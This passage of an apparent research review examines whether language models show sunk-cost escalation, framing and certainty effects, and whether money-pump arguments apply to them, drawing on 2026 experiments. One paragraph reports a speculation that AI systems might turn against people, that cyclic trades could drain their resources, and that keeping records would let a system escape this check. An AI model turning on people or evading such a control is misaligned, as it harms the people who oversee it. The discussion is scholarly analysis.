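| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it rarely switched. It abandoned its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

Centaur, a model finetuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, switched too early, although it should have been the most humanlike player if the biases reflect imitation. This is weak evidence against imitation because Centaur often gave invalid answers and generally played erratically. Gemini came close to the human results on every measure, but the human data were public and may have been in its training data.

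Several models persist too long in the game, but they may be repeating their previous answer rather than responding to what they would lose. In a separate game about brewing potions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 94% of the time, even though it got the recipe right only 17% of the time. Its persistence with one animal may be part of the same habit.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, included a control that the fishing game lacks. Their models searched a small collection of documents to answer questions about invented people and organizations. Before a model began, the researchers inserted a record of ten earlier search steps. In one condition, those steps followed a trail that led nowhere. In the other, they covered unrelated documents in about the same amount of text.

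Eight of the nine models tested with both histories were less likely to switch to the useful trail after the dead end than after the unrelated searches. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of trials after the unrelated searches and 23.5% after the dead end. The length of the history can't explain these differences, and neither can memorized facts, since the people and organizations were fictional.

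Xiao and Yu also described the same dead-end work either as the model's own or as a previous assistant's, and detected no difference between the two versions in any of ten models. People in Staw's experiment escalated most when they were personally responsible, so these models don't seem to be defending their own past choices. They may be continuing the pattern of earlier searches, much as models copied the currency preferences that Yechiam and Tarabeih described to them. They may also be following instructions, because the prompt with the dead-end record told them to "Continue your investigation from where you left off".

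### Testing role, deference and disposition separately

The models in Barkett and colleagues' experiments could have escalated because they were playing a role, because they were deferring to others, or because they have a disposition that past spending triggers only under pressure. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the past investment and the pressures independently, as Xiao and Yu varied the content and ownership of past work.

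Suppose the executive with the stock options gives the failing division 69% of the money after twenty years of investment. In a second version, the company has just acquired both divisions, but the options, the tuition bill and the financial prospects are the same. If the executive still gives the failing division 65%, past investment accounts for only 4 percentage points. Removing the pressures on the executive from both versions would show whether that 4-point difference depends on them.

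A researcher could next describe the executive in the prompt as famous for closing failing projects quickly. A model that is playing the role should then cut the funding, even though the past spending and the incentives haven't changed. To test for deference, the researcher could script the partner to argue for abandoning the division in half the trials and for continuing to fund it in the other half. A deferential model will go along with the partner in both halves. Keeping the decision secret from everyone else in the company would test whether the executive is protecting a reputation.

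If the model has a conditional disposition, past spending should increase its support for continuing a project by about the same amount whichever character it plays and whatever its partner says, as long as the model is under pressure. The effect should also appear in a new story, such as one about a hospital deciding whether to finish a computer system.

The stories should also make the choice closer than Bose's did, and then worsen the project's prospects step by step. Suppose a model would spend $3 million to finish the ferry terminal if it brought in $2.5 million, but not if it brought in $2 million, and would refuse in both cases if the unfinished terminal had been a gift. The model would then be willing to lose at least $500,000, but less than $1 million, because of the money already spent.

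## What money-pump arguments require of a chooser

Someone who finishes the ferry terminal because of the $8 million already spent on it makes one bad decision, whereas a money pump spreads the loss over a series of trades that each look like an improvement. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes about a man choosing between three university posts. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) adds a corrupt dean who charges the candidate $20 for each swap. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. If he starts with the full professorship, after three swaps he has it again and is $60 poorer.

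The candidate's preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Framing effects and the attraction of certainty are less obviously circular, but a trader can exploit both.

### Swapping a gamble for a sure sum and back

Suppose a chooser holds a ticket with a 1-in-3 chance of paying $600, and a trader offers $200 for it. The trader can describe the choice in two ways. Described as gains, the choice is between getting $200 for certain and having a 1-in-3 chance of getting $600. Described as losses from a possible $600, it is between losing $400 for certain and having a 1-in-3 chance of losing nothing and a 2-in-3 chance of losing all $600. Like the people in the disease problem, this chooser prefers the sure sum under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording. The trader charges $1 per trade,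 and the chooser values each trade at more than $1.

| Trade | Wording | Chooser gives up | Chooser receives | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gains | The ticket and $1 | $200 | $1 |
| Second | Losses | $200 and $1 | The ticket | $2 |

The chooser now has the same ticket as before and $2 less. If the ticket wins, they end up with $598 instead of $600, and if it loses, they lose $2 instead of breaking even. The trader can then start again with the gain wording.

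No single certainty equivalent fits these trades, because the chooser values the ticket at less than $199 under one wording and more than $201 under the other. Caution alone would not cause the problem, since someone who always values the ticket at $150 will sell it for $200 and refuse to buy it back at that price.

### A pump that spans a 25% event

People who show the certainty effect prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. A money pump based on these preferences can use a bag with one red ball and three white balls, so the chance of drawing red is 25%. One ticket pays $3,000 if the ball is red, and another gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the ball is red. Both tickets pay nothing if it is white.

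Before the draw, the first ticket gives a 25% chance of $3,000, and the second gives a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.8). The chooser starts with the first ticket and pays $1 to swap it for the second. If the ball is white, trading ends. If it is red, the chooser's ticket now gives an 80% chance of $4,000, and the trader offers to swap it for a sure $3,000 for another $1. The chooser accepts this trade too.

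| | White ball (75%) | Red ball (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the $3,000 ticket | $0 | $3,000 |
| Makes every trade on offer | −$1 | $2,998 |

The chooser loses $1 if the ball is white and $2 if it is red, for an average loss of $1.25. In both cases they would have done better by doing nothing.

These preferences violate the independence axiom, the subject of an earlier paper by Gustafsson, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. The white ball has the same probability and the same result with either ticket, so under the axiom it should not affect which ticket is better. This chooser ranks the tickets one way while a white ball is still possible and the other way once it isn't, and the trader collects a fee both before and after the draw.

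The axiom does not forbid caution. Suppose a chooser maximizes expected utility, which means that they give each outcome a value u, multiply it by its probability and add up the results. If u($0) is 0, a preference for the sure $3,000 means that

u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.2 × u($4,000),

so this chooser must also prefer the $3,000 ticket before the draw. For example, if u is the square root of the dollar amount, the sure $3,000 scores 54.8 and the 80% chance of $4,000 scores 50.6. Before the draw, the tickets score 13.7 and 12.6. This chooser gives up $200 of expected value for safety after a red ball, but has no reason to pay for either swap.

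### Choosers who see the trades coming

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim in the usual story treats each choice as if it were the last. If the chooser knew that they would take the $3,000 after a red ball, they would see no point in paying for the $4,000 ticket first. Gustafsson accepts this and requires the chooser to know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that you are irrational.

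His solution is to collect the money at the start. The chooser now begins with the $4,000 ticket, and the trader asks for $1 to go away. If the chooser refuses and the ball is red, the trader will come back and offer $3,000 for the ticket. The chooser reasons backwards and sees that they would accept that offer, so refusing to pay now means having a 25% chance of $3,000. They would rather have a 20% chance of $4,000, even after paying $1, so they pay. But they could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers.

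The candidate's circular preferences can be exploited in the same way. The dean asks for $20 to close the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, the dean will offer the assistant post. The candidate would accept the assistant post at the last step, so they would accept the associate post at the step before. They therefore pay $20 now to keep the full professorship. Because the candidate pays at once, the argument does not depend on guesses about how they would behave after making a mistake.

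A version for framing effects is possible but strange. A chooser thinking in terms of losses could pay $1 to stop the trader from coming back with the gain wording, knowing that it would tempt them to sell. But someone with that much insight would probably notice that the two wordings describe the same ticket. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the payoffs of two combined decisions for participants, everyone chose the better combination. The framing pump therefore works best on a chooser who never compares the descriptions, while the certainty pump can work even on someone who knows all the facts.

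### What has to be true of the chooser

A money-pump argument requires the same chooser to make all the trades. Suppose the morning clerk in a bookshop buys used atlases for $12 and the afternoon clerk sells them for $10. A customer can make $2 a day from the shop, even though neither clerk has inconsistent preferences. Two sessions with a language model could be like the two clerks, especially if the prompts set up different characters. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends fixing one role for each batch of test questions because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

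The outcomes also have to be the same from one trade to the next. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His reason is that staying at home would make him a coward if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. Staying at home is therefore a different outcome in each case. Someone who takes the sure $3,000 might similarly say that ending up with nothing feels worse when they could have had $3,000.

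If choosers could distinguish outcomes as finely as they liked, no choices would count as inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. A difference in cowardice passes this test, but the difference between "gain $200" and "lose $400 of $600" presumably doesn't. Without such a rule, a defender of framing effects could say that the two wordings offer different outcomes. Gustafsson also defines preference so that nobody can prefer X to Y and Y to X at once, and his pumps assume that preferences stay fixed during the trades. A framing reversal could be a change of mind caused by the wording, which his arguments don't cover.

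Money-pump arguments require a chooser to be willing to pay for what they prefer. Gustafsson thinks that anyone with a real preference for X over Y should be willing to give up at least some tiny amount to get X. This matters for language models because most framing experiments have them choose, at no charge, between two options that are equally good on average. A model might lean towards the sure $200 only because it has to answer, so its choice doesn't show that it would pay $1 to swap a lottery ticket for the $200. A model that calculates expected values would decline that swap, because the ticket is worth $200 on average and the sure sum is worth only $199 after the fee.

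Gustafsson assumes that a chooser offered $3,000 after a red ball is drawn should consider only the options still open, and not what they could have had by deciding differently before the draw. The same principle implies that the town should ignore the $8 million.

A chooser could reject that principle by adopting a plan and keeping to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. The plan for the $4,000 ticket would be to pay nothing before the draw and turn down the $3,000 afterwards. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. He thinks it is irrational for the chooser to turn down the $3,000 while still preferring it. If making the plan changes what they prefer, they avoid the pump only by giving up the preferences it was meant to discredit. If the plan leaves them unable to accept, they have used an option that wasn't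 part of the original problem, and a trader could make that option expensive. They might also care about not being pumped for its own sake, but by the time the offer comes, they may already have lost the chance to keep everything for free, which Gustafsson regards as a sunk cost.

These replies persuasively criticize the chooser's reasons, but the trader still makes no money, because a resolute chooser keeps both the ticket and the dollar. An engineer who wants a trading program to stop losing money may accept a resolute one even if philosophers consider it irrational.

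Finally, the loss must matter to the chooser. Gustafsson allows the fee to be in any currency the chooser cares about. Most experiments with language models use imaginary money or tokens, and a model's stated preference for more tokens may only reflect the prompt. If the model doesn't care how many tokens it has, losing some is not a failure by its own standards.

### Thornley's objection

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein describes a persistent idea among people who work on AI safety that future systems may come to maximize expected utility because this protects them from money pumps. One critic he cites, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, objects that no theorem shows that a chooser who does not maximize expected utility is liable to lose out in this way.

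The theorem people often have in mind is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which proves that a chooser's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. It doesn't involve trades or losses, so getting from a broken axiom to a loss requires added premises like those above, which a chooser may not satisfy. A theorem by de Finetti, which Andrews proposes using to test models, does connect inconsistency directly with a guaranteed loss, but it concerns the probabilities at which someone would bet, not their preferences between outcomes.

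The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* calls the axioms other than independence "relatively uncontroversial". Thornley disagrees about completeness, the requirement that for any two options a chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a nurse can't decide between a job in Lagos and a job in Lima. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar a year for the Lima job would make her prefer it. It doesn't, so she has what philosophers call a preferential gap. She might swap the Lima job for the Lagos job, then swap back to the Lima job at a dollar a year less than before, without either swap going against her preferences.

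Thornley answers that the nurse can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap without acting against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the worse-paid Lima job to Lagos. Gustafsson replies to a similar proposal that, once she has given up the better Lima job, nothing about the remaining options makes it irrational to take the worse one. Others reply that a nurse who followed the policy for long enough would look to an observer as if she had complete preferences. The prediction about AI systems depends on her having to lose money, and neither reply shows that she must.

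The policy is less helpful to someone with the $4,000 ticket. To avoid paying the trader, they have to refuse $3,000 after a red ball even though they prefer it. The money pump that exploits them also doesn't require completeness. Gustafsson uses completeness to defend a stronger version of independence, in which the preference for $3,000 must carry over to the tickets before the draw. He needs fewer assumptions to show only that the preference must not reverse. Thornley's objection therefore weakens the prediction that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, but it leaves the argument against this reversal mostly intact.

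### Irrational, correctable or exploitable

People use money pumps to argue that a chooser is irrational, that training or selection will remove its pattern of choices, or that someone can exploit a user who relies on it. Each claim requires something different to be true of a language model.

The charge of irrationality requires the most of a chooser. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would force a chooser into a bad trade in some possible situation, even if that situation never arises. But the preferences must exist and belong to a single chooser. He understands a preference as a disposition to rank options in a certain way when comparing them, and the ranking must be psychologically real. If a model only continues text about a cautious saver and then text about a gambler, it has no such ranking of its own, so the inconsistency doesn't make it irrational, just as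 a novelist isn't irrational for writing a character who throws money away on pointless swaps.

So this conclusion requires something like the disposition reading, but a weaker version in which the model need not show the same attitude in every task or keep it for long. Someone who held the two conflicting preferences for one afternoon would be irrational for that afternoon. On the persona view, the criticism would apply to the character if it held both preferences throughout the conversation. But a disposition is not enough by itself, because a chooser with conflicting preferences can still dispute the premises about plans and about which outcomes are the same.

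The prediction that training will remove the pattern requires behavior regular enough to correct and a process that responds to losses. It doesn't require the model to have a ranking of its own. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a system that corrects itself would have to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make it a priority, want to change because of that loss, and be able to alter its own preferences. The candidate in the dean's office might meet none of these conditions, since each swap looked worth $20 at the time.

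Developers can do the correcting instead, but only with some kinds of training. The forum post *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* points out that a language model that learns chess by imitation gets the same reward whether it wins or loses. Similarly, a model that learns from the writing of people who overpay for certainty does well in pretraining by predicting that they will overpay again, so money-pump arguments give no reason to expect pretraining to remove the habit.

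The feedback can come from training penalties as well as real losses. Andrews proposes generating artificial choice problems, asking a model to solve them, and penalizing it according to how far its answers are from fitting any consistent preferences. One family of measures estimates how much money an opponent could extract from the model. Andrews notes that these measures can jump when a choice changes only slightly, and suggests smoother alternatives for training. Conflicting answers to two descriptions of the same problem also count as a violation. A developer can use these methods without knowing whether the model is imitating people.

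But the feedback could remove the losses without removing the bias. A model might learn to choose the $3,000 ticket before the draw, or to keep its 80% chance of $4,000 afterwards. It might also learn to refuse any swap with a fee, yet still choose differently under gain and loss wording when there is no fee. Whether the correction spreads depends on what caused the choices. Training on tickets might also change how the model handles pensions if one disposition produces the bias everywhere, but it might leave the pension advice unchanged if the model is drawing on different texts in each case.

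Being exploitable requires the least of a chooser. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant buy and sell tickets on her behalf. A trader finds that the assistant sells when a message mentions gains and buys when it mentions losses, and uses two messages to take $2 from her account. This works whether the assistant is copying people, playing a cautious character or acting on an attitude of its own. The assistant doesn't need to care about the money either, since the money is hers.

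The trader can profit even if the assistant isn't fully predictable. Suppose the assistant made paid swaps at the rates at which GPT-4.1 made free choices in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, taking the sure option every time under the gain wording and 38% of the time under the loss wording. In 62% of first rounds, the woman would get her ticket back and be $2 poorer. In the other 38%, she would have $200 and have paid $1, while the trader would hold a ticket also worth $200 on average. The trader would earn an average of about $1.62 a round at her expense. She would no longer be certain to lose each time, so this isn't strictly a money pump.

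A chooser could also protect herself from a money pump without correcting her bias, for example by having software block any series of trades that buys back a ticket at a loss. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues have shown that money pumps can exploit intransitive preferences in language models.

### Goldstein's argument about next-word predictors

Goldstein makes the much stronger claim that language models' preferences are bound to be intransitive because of how the models work. His argument starts from the probabilities of possible next words, and it applies whether the software always picks the most likely word or draws one at random. Suppose we ask a model, in separate sessions, to choose between each pair of three actions, A, B and C.

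He assumes that the model's probabilities follow the meaning of the questions, which he calls semantic coherence. For example, the model should answer "yes" to "Is A true?" with the same probability as it answers "no" to "Is A not true?" For questions about preferences, he imagines that the model's answers reflect a single set of probabilities for complete rankings of the three actions.

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
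|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

Rankings with A above B have a total probability of 0.6 (0.4 + 0.2), so a model that gives the most likely answer chooses A over B. The total is also 0.6 for rankings with B above C and for those with C above A. The model therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, like the candidate in the dean's office, even though every ranking in the table is consistent. A committee of ten people with these rankings would produce the same cycle if it voted on one pair at a time.

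Goldstein thinks random drawing makes matters worse, since any two rankings that disagree can then produce a circle. Random drawing does make circles possible in more cases, but it also makes each one less certain. With the probabilities in the table, three independent answers form a circle in either direction 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). A trader would often have to repeat an offer before the model accepted it.

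The example is sound, but it doesn't show that circles are inevitable. If one ranking has a probability above 0.5, a model that gives the most likely answer will follow that ranking on every pair. Spreading the probability over several rankings isn't enough to produce a circle either, although Goldstein suggests it is. Suppose the rankings A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A each have a probability of 1/3. The model will choose B over A, B over C and A over C, which is consistent. A circle requires the rankings to disagree in a particular way, and predicting the next word doesn't guarantee that they will.

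He argues that training keeps models uncertain, because people give many different answers to the same question and developers penalize extreme predictions. That is plausible for a model fresh from pretraining, but less convincing for one that has gone through post-training and writes out its reasoning first. If the text so far ends with a calculation that A averages $10 and B averages $8, followed by "so I choose", the next word is very likely to be A. The model is still predicting words, but here the most likely word names the better option.

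This weakens Goldstein's broader point, which relies on probability and expected value having different structures. He is right that they differ, since the probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities, whereas the expected value of getting one of two prizes lies between the values of the prizes. But a system that works with one kind of number can still compute the other.

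He also accepts that a model could avoid circular preferences by giving up some semantic coherence. It could first choose between A and B and between B and C, then make its choice between A and C consistent with those answers. He expects this to make the model worse at predicting text, since real people's answers vary, but leaves how much worse to experiments. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that Llama 2 and 3 models generally did satisfy transitivity, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that they can't.

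### Are predicted probabilities preferences?

If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, it doesn't follow that it wants A, just as a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance doesn't necessarily want rain. Goldstein infers a model's preferences from its choices rather than from these probabilities, and he denies that the probabilities work as beliefs do in people. A person's beliefs combine with desires to make some actions attractive, but he sees no desires connecting a model's probabilities to its words.

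Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) are more willing to find beliefs in these probabilities. They measure how strongly a model believes a claim by the probability it gives to assenting when asked about it, and they argue that rules of coherence apply to some language models. Even if they are right, a strength of belief is not a preference, since a model could be quite sure that a ticket is worth $200 without wanting to own it.

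Goldstein points out that the more incoherent a model's choices are, the weaker the case that it has preferences at all. This complicates his argument, because a model without preferences can't have irrational ones. The title of his paper could still be true, since something without preferences isn't an ideally rational agent, but the model wouldn't be irrational in the way the professor is. A trader could still exploit its choices, whatever we called them.

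Goldstein's argument also applies mainly to questions asked in separate sessions. Within one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answers, so if it has already chosen A over B and B over C, the most likely continuation may well be to choose A over C. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice and suggests that each conversation might contain a separate agent with its own consistent preferences.

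There is some evidence for this from forecasting, where he makes a parallel argument. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model puts A at 30%, B at 40% and "A or B" at 30%. Someone can sell it $100 bets on A and B for $30 and $40, and buy a $100 bet on "A or B" from it for $30. The model loses $40 whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for guaranteed losses of this kind in forecasts of share prices. gpt-oss-120B's forecasts were inconsistent when it answered each question in a separate session, but almost perfectly consistent when it answered all 14 together. The inconsistency seems to come more from steady answers that don't fit together than from randomness, because 95% of its answers were identical each time.

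Goldstein suggests that if powerful AI systems ever turned against people, we might be able to drain their resources by offering them one bad trade after another. It wouldn't matter whether the systems had preferences or knew about the trick, as long as their answers stayed cyclical. But he concedes that a system that remembers its earlier trades may escape, and says that keeping conversations short could be safer. A system that kept its own records would be harder to catch, since it would only need to write down what it started with and what it had paid so far, and check the note before accepting the next offer.

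## Whether models' measured choices are coherent enough

Suppose an assistant sells a concert ticket for $80 on Monday and buys it back for $85 on Tuesday. It may value the ticket more when it doesn't have it, in which case a trader can repeat the two trades and gain $5 each time. It may have no strong preference and have answered at random both times. Or it may have chosen whichever option was listed first. A researcher can't tell which explanation is right from one pair of trades, but can by repeating both offers many times and swapping the order of the options.

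Several tests published in 2026 do some of this. Most recorded choices or prices without letting anyone trade with the models, so we have to infer from the results whether a money pump would succeed.

### A noisy preference or none

A chooser with a real preference can still make mistakes. Economists describe this with a random utility model, in which the chooser adds a random error to the value of each option and takes the option with the higher total. Under a standard assumption about the errors, the probability of choosing A over B is

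P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(V_A − V_B))),

where V_A and V_B are the values of the options and κ measures how strongly value guides the choice. If κ is 0, the chooser takes each option half the time, however much better one of them is. If κ is above 0, mistakes are common between options of similar value and rare between options far apart. So a noisy preference leaves a pattern that the absence of a preference does not.

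Buchanan and Foster point out that language models pick words by this same rule. The network gives every candidate word a score, called a logit, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. When a model has to answer with the single letter A or B, the difference between the two logits corresponds to κ(V_A − V_B). Researchers can read the logits of open models directly, but for closed models they estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

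Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the returns vary. None of the models reasoned before answering. The value they fitted to the choices was

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

with μ and σ in percent. A positive β means that the model is risk-averse, and all twelve were.

The models differed much more in κ. Qwen3 14B had a κ of 0.63, so, leaving aside the order of the options, it would choose a portfolio worth 5 points more than the alternative 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B had a κ of 0.04 and would do so only 55% of the time. Llama still ranked the portfolios in an orderly way, since the fitted formula accounts for 89% of the variation in its logit gaps. But a researcher who saw only a few dozen of its answers might conclude that it had no preference.

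That ranking changed when Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios more tersely. Llama's estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Starting from a return of 10%, Llama would have needed about six more percentage points of return to accept a standard deviation of 30% instead of 20% under the original wording, but less than a tenth of a point under the terse wording. Gemma 4's estimated β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. On this task, the disposition reading fits Gemma 4 fairly well but Llama badly.

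### Circles and positions

Buchanan and Foster tested for circular preferences by taking sets of three portfolios and offering two at a time. They averaged over both orders of presentation and scored only the sets in which the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The table gives some of their scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Chains that didn't end in a circle | Identical portfolios treated alike | Odds unchanged by a worse third option |
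|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Circles were rare except in Haiku, where one chain in seven ended in a circle. Some of Haiku's circles may have arisen by chance among portfolios that it ranks almost equally, because Buchanan and Foster estimated each of its choice rates in this test from 25 answers. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* accounted for chance by comparing the choices of ten Llama models with two statistical models of a transitive chooser. It found violations of transitivity only in the versions trained for chat.

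The other two columns look much worse. A score near 0 for identical portfolios means that the model almost always picked the same letter when A and B were the same. The last column measures the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio worse than both of the others, the odds between the original two shifted, though the same one usually remained the more likely choice.

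In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, position decided none of seven open models' choices where one portfolio was plainly better, but it decided 14% of those where a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% of those where the two portfolios were equally good by the model's own estimated values. These results contradict their claim that the position bias has no economic consequence because choosing A over an identical B costs nothing.

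A trader could use the second and third of these figures to profit from the model. Listing a portfolio first made it more attractive to Qwen3 14B by about as much as an extra 2.2 percentage points of return, on average. Suppose the model holds one of two portfolios that it values equally. The trader offers to swap it for the other, listing that one first and cutting its return by half a percentage point. Under the formula, the model accepts about three-quarters of the time, and the trader can repeat any offer it refuses. Swapping back in the same way leaves the model with its original portfolio at a full percentage point less return. This result is calculated and wasn't observed in an experiment. The menus never described either portfolio as the model's own, and doing so might weaken the effect.

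When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain themselves before choosing, the position effect grew in all four, and in Qwen3 8B it switched to favoring the second option.

### Prices that don't add up

An assistant that books hotels has to turn a remark such as "I like quiet rooms but I'm on a budget" into numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such numbers are consistent with one another. They gave six models a short description of a user's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, the model estimated the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, it was shown two items with listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change for the user to find the offers equally good.

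Suppose a model's answers put the most the user would pay at $500 for room X and $400 for room Y. If the hotel lists X at $300 and Y at $250, X is the better offer, since it leaves the user $200 ahead and Y leaves them $150 ahead. Y's price would have to fall by $50 to make the two offers equally good. If the model instead answers that they would be equally good with Y's price $20 higher, that answer implies that Y is the better offer, which is inconsistent with its earlier answers.

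Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times. They treated each answer as the sum of the amount implied by the best-fitting values, a persistent discrepancy, and random error. Averaging the 15 answers shrinks the random error but leaves the discrepancy. They also let each item have any dollar value, so the discrepancy can't come from a wrong formula for how much something like a shorter flight is worth.

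| Model | Misfit, flights (% of price) | Misfit, hotels (% of price) | Clear reversals, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 19.9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 18.9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 19.2 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 23.2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 36.0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 44.9 | 1 |

For five of the models, the misfit was statistically significant in all nine combinations of user description and type of item. For Qwen it was significant in only four, presumably because its answers varied more from one call to the next, although its misfit for hotels was the largest. Clear reversals, in which answers to the two kinds of question favored different offers by more than chance could explain, were uncommon. Far more often, the answers differed in amount.

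These judgments show that GPT-5.5 gives incompatible estimates of what a described user wants, not that it wants incompatible things itself. A model may also answer the first kind of question with the usual price of such a room rather than what the user would pay. Ford and colleagues did not put the questions to people, whose answers about willingness to pay are known to depend on how they are asked.

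Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a pattern that a trader could use more directly. People usually demand more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, had an average selling price below its average buying price, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The human pattern leads to missed trades, but the model's leads to losses, because a trader can buy a mug from it for $4, sell the mug back for $6, and start again.

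Imitation of described behavior doesn't easily explain this, since the psychology literature describes the reverse. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful makes the models default to fair prices instead of self-serving ones. But the published gap is between averages over many items, and a model shown its own earlier selling price might not agree to pay more than that price.

### Tests of the axioms

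Tak and colleagues also tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. To test completeness, they swapped the order of two options and counted a changed choice as a violation. To test transitivity, they used sets of three comparisons, including moral ones about lying, telling the truth or staying silent when a life is at stake. To test continuity, they offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble paying $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in five-point steps, over which a consistent chooser should switch only once. Models that reason before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that don't, across several families and sizes.

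The independence test is easier than it sounds. In Tak and colleagues' example, a choice between $30 and $20 becomes a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise. The first option is better in both cases, and the model is instructed to maximize its money. People who show the certainty effect would also pass, because their preferences reverse only when they have to trade off a larger prize against a safer one. A model that passes could therefore still lose money to the pump with the $3,000 and $4,000 tickets.

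One transcript shows how a model can give an odd answer without having odd preferences. Offered a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-4B wrote that an AI can't receive money and concluded "Indifferent", but then answered $30. If it had stopped at "Indifferent", we would have learned only how it understood the question, not how it values money.

Andrews recommends a different test, based on shopping. Suppose someone buys a basket of apples when they could have afforded a basket of pears, and later, at new prices, buys the pears when the apples would have been cheaper. No utility function in which more is better can explain both purchases. Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases fits some such function if and only if it contains no contradiction of this kind, either directly or through a chain of purchases. Researchers can therefore test for consistency without guessing what the chooser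 likes.

One measure of inconsistency is how much a researcher must shrink the budgets in these comparisons before the contradictions disappear. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's choices required an average cut of less than 0.3%, smaller than the cut people's choices required in similar experiments. But each decision involved only two goods and the model saw few budgets, so it had few opportunities to contradict itself. He also cites work by Wen in which assigning models expert personas, such as an economist, made their choices substantially less consistent.

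### Do models have utilities?

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues claimed that language models have values of their own, which become more coherent as models grow. They had models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 510, and found that a utility function could represent the choices. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar reply that fitting a function to a fixed list of choices proves little, because real values should carry over to new cases.

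A model that prefers cleaning up a river to building a library should also prefer an even cleaner river to the library. If it chooses the library instead, its preferences form a circle, because it also prefers the cleaner river to the less clean one. Ajayi and colleagues wrote 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A ladder passed against one of those other outcomes if the model never became less likely to choose the ladder's version as that version improved.

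With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1% and the smallest version, Nano, 25.3%. With reasoning on, the rates rose to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%. Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings, which counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale.

The pass rate is an imperfect guide to circles, though. A drop of one answer in 20 counts as a failure, but it creates a circle only if the model switches from mostly choosing the river to mostly choosing the library. And a model that always picked the first option would pass everywhere, because it would choose every version exactly half the time. Ajayi and colleagues added measures of the overall trend to address some of these problems.

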